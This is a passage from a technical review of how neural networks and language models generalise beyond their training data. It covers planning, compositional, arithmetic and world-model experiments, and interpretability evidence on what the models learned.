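Neuhaus and colleagues varied several properties of their frozen-lake task. The table shows results for copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on 1,000 maps with sides of 3 to 6 squares and given each map as a list of coordinates. The last column includes only larger maps whose start and goal were at least six squares apart along one axis, farther apart than in any training map.

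| Text before the answer | Training sizes | Larger maps, any distance | Larger maps, distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Reasons for each move, in words | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Reasons and updated coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| A* search record | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The direct-answer copy extrapolates fairly well to larger maps, with 60% success, but it almost never succeeds when the goal is far from the start. A larger map doesn't always require a longer route, since the start and goal of a 10×10 map may be only three squares apart, a distance familiar from training. Keeping track of the coordinates helped with distant goals, but explaining each move in words made no real difference.

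The copies that tracked coordinates still barely extrapolated to longer routes. No shortest route in training had more than 14 moves, and these copies, like the one trained on search records, had some success up to 15 moves and failed beyond that. The direct-answer copy's success rate was close to zero above nine moves. Routes of 10 to 14 moves were rare in training but did occur, so its failure at those lengths was inside the support of the training data.

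The copy trained on search records had difficulty with routes that needed many turns, even on maps of the training sizes. It solved 46% of these maps when every shortest route needed at least five turns, and 10% when every route needed at least eight. This suggests that the copy had learned a search that works on typical maps, and that it scored 98% partly because few of the maps in that test required many turns. Further training on 1,000 difficult maps, where every route used all four directions, raised its success on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%.

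Models that received the maps as pictures did worse. The direct-answer copy solved 74% of maps at the training sizes but only 1% of larger maps with distant goals. LatentUM, another model that plans from pictures, generates an internal visual representation after each move. It solved 99% of maps at the training sizes, slightly more than the best copy in the table, so it would rank first by interpolation. But it solved only 27% of larger maps and 4% of those with distant goals.

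### New rules and new names

All these tests kept the rules of the task the same. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) changed the rules too in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, such as stacking blocks and loading ferries. The problems were written in PDDL, a formal language that lists the possible actions and each action's conditions and effects. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

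The prompt contained the complete rules of the new domains, so a general planner could have solved these problems. In its failed plans, the model wrote correct PDDL, gave the actions suitable arguments and rarely broke the conditions for an action, but it looped or wandered without approaching the goal. It seems to have learned to identify which actions are possible, which is part of planning, but not how to choose among them in an unfamiliar domain. A score that counts only complete valid plans does not measure this partial ability.

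Belcamino and colleagues also trained versions of the model on rewritten problems. Success in the trained domains was 71.4% with arbitrary symbols in place of all the meaningful names, and 72.2% with a more compact notation for plans. They conclude that the model depends heavily on surface form, but most of each drop comes from a single domain. With arbitrary symbols, success on Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%, while the average for the other nine domains fell only from 81% to 79%. With the compact notation, Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%, and the rest fell from 82% to 80%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Blocksworld had also swung from 96% to 50% and back to 90% during the original training, so its collapse may partly reflect an unstable training run.

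Reinforcement learning with an automatic plan checker raised the compact version's score to 78.1% in the trained domains but left it at zero in the new ones. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that ten domains may be too few for a model to learn what planning problems have in common.

An even smaller change can make a planner fail. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) built a planner that is extremely reliable over long sequences of moves. It runs a small transformer in a loop. At each step, the transformer reads one instruction from an external memory, then writes the resulting action, any new instructions and a pointer to the next instruction to read. Because it never has to read the whole history, its task stays about equally easy however long the plan becomes.

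The researchers trained the model from scratch on Blocksworld, using 500 problems for each number of blocks from 5 to 40. It learned to take the starting stack apart and then build the required one, and it solved every test problem, including all 40,320 possible starting orders of eight blocks. A version with a simpler memory solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to 20 disks. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves.

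The planner fails when one block has a number that never appeared in training, or when there are more blocks than in training. Futuhi and Sturtevant report both failures but give no figures for either. The million-move solution shows that the transformer can keep following a taught procedure for a very long time without a mistake. It is not evidence of length scaling, because training also included instructions from 20-disk puzzles.

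Futuhi and Sturtevant explain that the transformer has never learned what the new token means. New block numbers are therefore a poor test of planning, as unfamiliar coordinates would have been in the mazes of Kim and colleagues. Still, a person would treat a new block number as just another label, and the planner evidently had not learned that labels are interchangeable. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the labels in every graph, so their models practiced with each label in every role.

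### A different answer for each kind of novelty

| Study | What was new | What stayed familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | The map | Links between squares, route lengths | Above 90% |
| Tong and colleagues | Routes of 31–40 moves, after at most 20 | Links between squares | 53% |
| Xu and colleagues | Depth eight, after training at five | Type of graph and labels | Better than chance |
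| Neuhaus and colleagues, with search records | Map size and distance | Rules and notation | 74% |
| Belcamino and colleagues | The domain and its rules | The PDDL language | 0% |
| Futuhi and Sturtevant | The number of one block | Everything else | Failure |

How well a network handles a changed problem seems to depend on whether training gave it practice with the part that changed. The amount of change doesn't predict the result. The planner fails when a single block number is replaced, but Tong and colleagues' network performs almost as well on a map where every square is new, because it had already learned how those squares connect. A general measure of distance from the training data would wrongly rank the new map as the harder test.

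The rows don't rank the kinds of novelty by difficulty, since the models, training data and scores all differ. A large pretrained model's training data, for instance, would include the number that made the block planner fail. The two rows from Tong and colleagues are the best comparison because they cover the same kind of network with the same training. Testing only new maps would suggest that the network had learned to find shortest routes, but testing longer routes casts doubt on that. The results fit a network that has learned which way to go when the goal is within about 20 moves, but picks the right direction less reliably when the goal is farther away.

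## Recombining known parts: commands, arithmetic and learned skills

New combinations became the standard test of whether a system has learned rules because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system that only stores answers will soon be tested on a combination it hasn't stored. Testers can also use only familiar parts, which rules out an unfamiliar word or number as the cause of a failure.

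### A verb without its combinations

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It pairs each of 20,910 commands, which use only 13 words, with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, and tested them on four kinds of new command. The table shows the results of the best of 180 designs on each test.

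| What the test commands contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands, absent from training | 99.8% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that phrase only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that word only by itself | 1.2% |

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks. A network trained on only 2% of the commands still got 54% of the rest right, and one trained on 4% got 93%. Lake and Baroni found that in the 2% case, every test command without "and" or "after", including those that formed half of a longer command, had also occurred in training, eight times on average. The network could therefore translate a longer command by translating its two familiar halves and joining the results.

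The networks could not carry out longer commands containing "jump", although the bare word made up about a tenth of their training examples. "Turn left" was much easier because its action also occurs in the answers to other commands. A network that learns "walk left" has to write a left turn followed by a walk, so it gets practice in placing left turns. During training, the networks wrote the jump action only in answer to "jump" alone.

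Even with "turn left", where the networks did well, the errors were odd. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on pairs of commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice", though it could translate each of those alone. When the researchers added combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy rose gradually, from 38% with eight examples to 88% with 32. Someone who had worked out that "jump" is a verb like "walk" would presumably get all the combinations right at once.

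### How later methods solved SCAN

One later method trained a network on many versions of the task in which the verbs swapped meanings, so the network had to look up each verb's meaning. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) reports that this method scored 99.95% on "jump" but only 16.64% on longer sequences. So a network can learn to put a new verb into known patterns without getting any better at handling longer sequences. Transformers did no better on length at first, and the two that *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) tested got none of the longer sequences right.

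*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also questioned the test itself, arguing that a model may not need strong generalization to do well on SCAN. Hupkes and colleagues mention that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. Their higher score therefore did not mean they had mastered the rules.

Large language models eventually solved SCAN from a prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), eight examples showed the model how to split a long command into short ones, and 14 more showed it how to translate short commands into actions. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that this method raised the accuracy of one GPT-3 model from 16.7% to 99.7%. The same review mentions the objection that an ability so dependent on the prompt is fragile and can't be real competence.

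It is fairer to credit both the researchers and the model. The researchers chose translation examples that covered the meaning of every kind of command, and they demonstrated how to break down long commands. The model then had to carry out the procedure reliably, which the recurrent networks could not do. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so its commands may have been in the model's pretraining data.

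### Multiplication from fragments

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to language models and arithmetic. They claimed that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of problems they have already seen. Their tasks included multiplication and logic puzzles about who lives in which house. With two houses, for example, the clues "the cat lives in the first house" and "Ann doesn't own the cat" place Ann in the second.

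In "Faith and Fate", researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to 3 by 3 or 4 by 2 digits, and separately on about 41,000 logic puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. The models were almost perfect on new problems of the training sizes but much worse on larger ones. Training them to write out every step, an early form of chain of thought, did not help beyond the training sizes. The researchers also kept training one multiplication model long after it had stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000, but it still did not learn the general method.

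To test whether models were matching fragments, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of steps. To work out 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The fragment that ends with carrying the 6 also occurs in 7 × 29. The longer fragment that ends with 34 occurs in far fewer problems, such as 7 × 149, because it requires the digits 7, 4 and 9 in the right places. For each step in a model's written solution, the team counted how often the same step, with everything it depended on, had occurred in the training data. These fragments had occurred there significantly more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

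We would expect this from a model that matches fragments, but it is only a correlation. Calculations with fewer digits recur more often and are easier, so a model that had learned the rules but sometimes made errors could show the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues compared fragments with the same number of successive steps, which only partly removes this problem.

Their analysis of errors is harder to explain away. On 4-by-2-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. The model evidently didn't get those answers from the steps it wrote. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised question-answer pairs in pretraining.

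*Faith and Fate* also argues on theoretical grounds that models fail on long problems because small errors accumulate from step to step. This applies to any fallible solver, including a person. How soon it matters depends on the error rate per step and on whether the solver can notice and fix mistakes. The small planner that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi shows that a transformer's error rate can be extremely low. The scores in *Faith and Fate* therefore reflect how GPT-3 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 performed, and do not show what transformers in general can do.

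### Multiplying by five

A more recent experiment sets up the same contrast as "jump" and "turn left", but with numbers instead of verbs. *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?* (Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The rule was always $z=ax+by$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 9. The prompt gave values of $x$, $y$ and $z$, but never $a$ or $b$. For instance, from (132, 5532, 5796) and (355, 22, 732), the model could infer that $a=2$ and $b=1$, then calculate $z$ for a new $x$ and $y$.

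They fine-tuned copies of ByT5, a Google model with 580 million parameters, and replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the copies couldn't rely on arithmetic the model had already learned. In every test problem, $a$ was 5. The copies differed in whether 5 had appeared as a coefficient during training. The last column shows how often a linear probe could identify $a$ and $b$ from activations in the part of the network that processes the prompt.

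| Use of 5 as a coefficient in training | Accuracy, 2 examples | Accuracy, 4 examples | Probe, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both $x$ and $y$ | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |
| For $y$ only | 47% | 83% | 99.3% |
| Never | 0% | 7% | 99.3% |

A model that had learned to multiply $y$ by 5 could usually apply this to $x$, which is a real case of systematicity, but a model that had never multiplied by 5 failed almost completely. In that second task, 5 falls in a gap in the middle of the training range, between 4 and 6, although Shinto and colleagues call the task extrapolation. The model had also seen 5 as a digit in $x$, $y$ and $z$, so only multiplication by 5 was new. It evidently hadn't learned multiplication as one operation that works for any coefficient.

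The probe suggests that the failure comes after the model has processed the examples, because its activations already distinguish the new rule from the others. But the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of all 100 rules. A classifier can learn to recognise the activations for $a=5$ even if the rest of the network does not use them.

More varied training helped a lot. With 30 pairs of coefficients, none of which had $a=5$, test accuracy was 0.3%, and with 90 pairs it was 83%, although both models were nearly perfect on the rules they had trained on. Some of this difference arose simply because the smaller training sets also left out the largest coefficients, which the test still used for $y$.

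Wang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2025), using GPT-2 models and other mathematical functions. Given examples of an unfamiliar function, their models behaved as if fitting the closest function of the kind they had trained on.

### Rewards for chains of skills

Reinforcement learning might do better, because it rewards correct answers and lets the model find its own steps. It teaches models to combine skills mainly when the training problems already require some combining.

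He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their simplest task was editing a list. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], giving [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions count from 0). A chain might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on chains, with problem sizes of 5 to 10, and tested both on sizes up to 30.

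Training on single operations made the model better at them but gave little or no improvement on chains that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on chains improved both. The difference was largest on a task in which the results of separate branches of a calculation had to be combined at the end. The copy trained on the separate skills was almost perfect at each of them, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as problems grew. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one of them but mostly failed when a problem needed both.

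Models trained on short chains of problems can succeed on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

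This is one of the strongest positive results, but it may not show that the models learned to chain. If errors on the three problems were independent, raising accuracy on each problem from 74% to 89% would produce the gain seen in the smaller model. Testing the same problems separately, as Tong and colleagues did with the two parts of a route, would show how much of the improvement comes from chaining.

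Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the shape of the combination as well as its length. In their task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and write expressions of new shapes. They learned balanced shapes such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) first and remained weak at expressions that nest to the right, such as 20 − (3 × (4 + 1)). A plausible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it must write "20 −" before the part that makes 20 the right choice. If so, this is a small planning problem, like choosing the first move in a maze.

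It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to combine or only improves it. He and colleagues cite work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to nest one string function inside another, as in $f(g(x))$. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, argue that rewards mostly refine methods a model already has. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic with disguised numbers and controlled which methods it saw. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards.

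The researchers fine-tuned models on problems with two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. On the longer problems, models that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60%, and models that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. Models that had seen both, chosen at random for each problem, reached at least 95%, mostly by learning when to use each method. No model developed the method it lacked. Rewards could also make a model better at a method it already had, but only when the new problems were harder than those in fine-tuning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count learning to chain steps as one example of such improvement, and describe their findings as similar to Yuan's.

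All these results are compatible with the modest claim that rewards can extend a way of combining skills that a model already uses occasionally, but that practicing the skills separately rarely teaches a model to combine them.

### Written steps and real steps

Zhao and colleagues built the letter puzzle described earlier to test whether chains of thought still work after a change in the training distribution, and in their small models the chains mostly failed. Work by He and colleagues offers a partial reply. They fine-tuned one model on chains of thought that a program generated from templates, and compared it with a model that had learned from rewards. The template model did well on problems of the training sizes but much worse on larger ones, where the reward-trained model's performance dropped less.

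Supervised chains of thought can extrapolate, as the search records of Kim and colleagues did. The comparison by He and colleagues also varies both the training method and the writing format. The supervised model had to copy an unfamiliar template, while the model that learned from rewards could keep its own way of writing.

A chain of thought may also have little to do with the answer that follows it. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify), Alam and Rastogi (2025) used two problems for which they could check more than the final number. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The standard method is to sort them by finishing time and take each one that doesn't clash with those already taken. Training and test problems had different lengths.

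When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact list of activities, the model's most frequent answer out of 256 was right for 72% of the test problems. Its responses usually began with what looked like the sorting step, but the order was fully correct only about 2% of the time. On average, only about half of the activities were in the right relative order, though a partly sorted list might still be useful. When only the sorting step was rewarded, the model began to give the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

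Their other problem was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. Rewarding the model for the right length made it better at giving the length but left it poor at identifying the numbers. Using simple features of the list, Alam and Rastogi could predict 74% to 87% of the variation in the trained models' answers, but none in the original model's. They take this as a sign of shortcuts, but it is weak evidence on its own because some of the features came from patience sorting, an exact method for this problem, so a perfect solver's answers would be predictable too. The gap between right lengths and wrong subsequences is much better evidence of shortcuts.

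### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has learned a procedure uses it when the problem looks different. Their problems were plans in which some steps can happen at the same time. Suppose boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 20 once both are done. The shortest total time is 30 minutes, the length of the longest path through the steps. The researchers wrote each problem as an everyday description, as a graph, and as Python code with its input.

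Models trained on one form became good at that form, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to the others. This was true of supervised and reinforcement learning, and of models from three families. After training on graphs, a small Qwen model given a description added up all the times, which would give 35 minutes in the example. It may still have learned the procedure for graphs but failed to recognise the graph in the text.

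The order of training matters here. The table shows the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on descriptions after different kinds of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accuracy on descriptions |
|---|---|
| 80 steps on descriptions | 70% |
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on descriptions | 78% |
| 40 steps on descriptions, then 40 on graphs | 43% |

Training on graphs and then on descriptions worked better than twice as much training on descriptions alone, so something useful carried over from the graphs. In the cases that Lin and colleagues examined, the model trained on both compared several paths, while the model trained only on descriptions picked one. The first model seems to have partly learned this procedure from the graphs, but it needed practice to apply it to words. A test in a new format straight after the graph training would not have revealed this partial learning.

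### New mixtures and a reversed charge

A model can recombine familiar parts and still fail when one of them takes a new value. The clearest demonstration comes from physics simulators, not language models. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) trained networks with roughly 10,000 parameters to predict how charged particles move in an electromagnetic field.

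Of the three designs compared, one had no built-in physics. The second had locality built in, meaning that particles affected each other only through the field around them and all followed the same learned rule, but it still had to learn how a particle's charge affects its motion. The third had both locality and the fact that the force is proportional to the charge built in.

In the recombination test, the networks had trained on each kind of charge but not on the mixture used in the test. In the other test, they had trained only on positive charges and had to predict the motion of negative ones, which circle in the opposite direction. The researchers ran this test in two simulated systems, a grid and a ring-shaped cavity.

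| Built-in structure | New mixture, share correct | Reversed charge, grid | Reversed charge, cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 (chance) | 4 of 10 training runs passed | 2 of 10 |
| Locality | 0.896 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Locality and the role of charge | 0.979 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Locality was enough for the new mixture, because each particle met conditions that its learned rule already covered. (The result of 0.896 is far above chance, though it narrowly misses the 0.90 threshold that Wang and colleagues describe it as just clearing.) Locality was not enough for the reversed charge, because all the particles in training had circled the same way, so the network could fit the data by learning that direction and ignoring the charge. It mostly continued to do this in the cavity.

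The third design passed because people had supplied the rule for how charge works, so the network did not discover that law itself. When Wang and colleagues changed something whose role they had not supplied, such as the width of the particles in the cavity, the design's error was 111 times its usual level. The training data alone could not determine the right rule, as theory predicts for unseen values.

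### Which combinations reveal a procedure

Fragment matching works whenever a test problem splits into pieces that all occurred in training and are easy to join. Randomly chosen new combinations usually split this way, which is why the recurrent networks scored 99.8% on SCAN. A better test uses a familiar part in a role it never had in training, such as "jump" in a longer command or 5 as the coefficient of $x$. No stored fragment contains the part in that role, so the model has to represent the part separately from the contexts where it appeared. The training data must still show that the part belongs to the same category as others that fill the role, or failure may be a reasonable response to too little evidence.

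Longer chains are also informative if each step depends on the previous result and the tester has measured success on each step separately. Chains that branch and merge, or that require an early commitment, are harder to solve from fragments because the right choice depends on distant parts of the problem. The tester should also check the intermediate results, since models can reach right answers through wrong steps.

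A maze version of the "jump" test would be easy to build. The training data could include "down" only in mazes that take a single move, and use the other three directions in routes of every length. The test mazes would be no larger than the training mazes, but their routes would combine "down" with other moves. A model that had learned how each move changes the coordinates could solve them, but a model that relied on stretches of route from training would have seen none that combine "down" with other moves. A second test, the counterpart of the reversed charge, could swap the meanings of "up" and "down" in the maze's description. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

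## Looking inside networks that do and do not extrapolate

The Bayesian calculation above used invented numbers for how often models with and without internal structure pass an extrapolation test. To measure the real rates, researchers need a way to find the structure without relying on the test. They have done this for a few networks, most of them small, and sometimes found structure without extrapolation or extrapolation without structure. One model became much better at larger grids, but researchers found no sign of a new method inside it.

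### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Ablation removes some of the activations, usually by setting them to zero, to measure how much worse the network does without them. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether the answer changes to match the first input.

As with the multiplication rules in the previous section, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict the direction in which the player would leave each square of the puzzle. The probe scored 72% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when the researchers edited the network's activations to change the probe's prediction,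 the player's move changed to match only 7% of the time.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the network may store the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough edit can make a network behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the fact under study.

### Three models on a 4×4 grid

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on walks through 4×4 grids. Every square had a random two-letter name, and the names were new in each grid. A walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", so a model can work out the layout only from the directions.

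One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second, the shortest-path model, received a walk that visited all 16 squares of the grid exactly once, then a start and a goal. It learned to write a shortest route between them. A third model, the hybrid, was a copy of the shortest-path model trained further with input walks that were random, 10 to 50 steps long, and often missed part of the grid.

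| | Random-walk model | Shortest-path model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to write | One legal next step | A whole shortest route | A whole shortest route |
| Accuracy in training conditions | Above 96% after 30 steps | 100% | Above 97% |
| Accuracy on 5×5 grids | 98.3% | 3.6% on edge-to-edge routes | 42.2% overall, 78% on edge-to-edge routes |

The edge-to-edge routes need four moves in the same direction, which no 4×4 grid allows. The hybrid's accuracy fell to 17% on 6×6 grids.

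A linear probe could read the coordinates of each square from the random-walk model's activations. The share of the coordinates' variation that the probe explained ($R^2$) rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8 of 12. The two coordinates lay along almost perpendicular directions in the activations, like the axes of a map.

To find out when the model stopped needing the original directions, Baumgartner and colleagues used loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", which has to end at aa. They erased the activations of every direction word except the last. On loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model had evidently moved everything it needed from the directions into its activations for the squares. The ablation doesn't prove that the later layers use the exact coordinates that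 the probe reads, but the fact that both methods point to the same layer is some evidence that they do.

To see how the process starts, the researchers used patching: they copied the layer 1 output for one direction word into a different walk. The model then moved in the copied direction in 97.4% of trials.

The random-walk model had a shortcut as well as a map. After two or three steps, it tended to go back the way it had come, which is always legal, and it was right every time. At around 11 steps, this tendency was weaker and accuracy dropped to 71%. Beyond 30 steps, the tendency had almost disappeared and accuracy was above 96%. So the length of the prompt can determine whether a model uses a shortcut or a map to produce its answer.

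The other two models had no comparable map. In the shortest-path model, squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical representations. When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the direction words at successively later layers, both models recovered gradually. They conclude that both models keep working out positions from the sequence of moves, through all 12 layers. The further training raised success on edge-to-edge routes from 3.6% to 78% without changing this method.

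The hybrid's gain may have come partly from training on different kinds of walk. The shortest-path model scored 0% on walks of lengths not seen in its training, while the hybrid had trained on many lengths.

The three models did different tasks, so the 98.3% and the 3.6% are not comparable. The random-walk model only had to output one legal step, and a model that always reversed its last step would get a perfect score without any map. The random-walk model also never had to reach a goal, so there is no evidence that it could use its map to plan. The ablations differed too, using loops for one model and shortest routes for the others, so the tasks could explain some of the contrast between a sudden and a gradual recovery. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain the mechanism behind the goal-directed models' failures.

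Li and colleagues describe related evidence from an earlier study by Spies and colleagues, which found that maze-solving transformers build world models that affect their answers. The transformers could also reason with more features active than in training.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made a similar comparison on a much larger map of 4,580 Manhattan intersections. They trained transformers on routes written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The routes were either shortest routes, shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, or random walks. For origin-destination pairs absent from training, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

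The three models predicted legal turns nearly every time. This is a weak test, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They propose two stricter measures, compression and distinction recall. In the small maze, "right, right" and "right, left, right, right" both lead to (2,0), so the same continuations are legal after either. Compression is the share of such pairs for which the model allows the same continuations. "Right" and "right, right" lead to different squares, and going up is legal only after "right, right". Distinction recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model correctly allows from one square but not the other.

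The researchers also tested the models' robustness by forcing them to take detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
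| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The compression scores show that the three models' predictions depend on the route taken as well as the current location, although a driver with a map could ignore the route. The probe results alone would not reveal this dependence, and would suggest that all three models track their location well.

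Distinction recall is a slightly unfair test of the models trained on shortest routes, because it ignores any continuation containing a turn to which the model gives a probability below 1%. A model that has learned to avoid pointless turns will score badly even if it has learned the street map correctly. Poor compression scores are harder to excuse, because the shortest route onwards from an intersection doesn't depend on the route taken to reach it.

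The shortest-route model often failed even when detours were rare. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, about a third of similar routes would contain at least one detour. Its success rate fell by nearly that much, from 99% to 69%, which suggests that it rarely recovered from even one detour.

The model trained on shortest routes has to extrapolate to handle detours, because no shortest route contains a wrong turn. Random walks consist mostly of wrong turns, so the random-walk model had seen many of them in training. It also had 39 times as much training text and about 17 times as many parameters. Its success with detours may therefore owe more to practice than to a better map. The same caution applies to two models of the board game Othello. The one trained on synthetic games did well on both measures and coped with forced moves, while the one trained on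 championship games did neither.

The random-walk model's map was still wrong. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by its routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate, and that map was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes were evidently not just random errors in following a correct map.

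Large language models show a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about how three people are seated, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set.

Compression and distinction are calculated from a model's outputs, so they measure how coherently it behaves rather than its internal workings. They are therefore less useful for testing the proxy, since incoherent behaviour and failure after a detour are closely related symptoms.

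### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of force, or only regularities like Kepler's ellipses (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained it on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It made almost perfect predictions on new systems, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

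They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its other predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that described the model's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

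The general method, called an inductive bias probe, is to fine-tune a model on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. If the model has learned to organise its inputs by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same answer on every task. On a simple task about moving along a line of five positions, a pretrained transformer always predicted legal moves but scored only 0.48 for this consistency, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71.

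The models seem to have learned enough of the state to predict the next move and not much more. When the researchers fine-tuned an Othello model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Such errors don't make predictions of legal moves any worse, so training on those predictions would not correct them.

This is good evidence that accurate interpolation doesn't guarantee a coherent model of the world. But it isn't independent evidence that structure leads to extrapolation, because the inductive bias probe infers the structure from how a model extrapolates from small datasets.

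Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were close together, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use.

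| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

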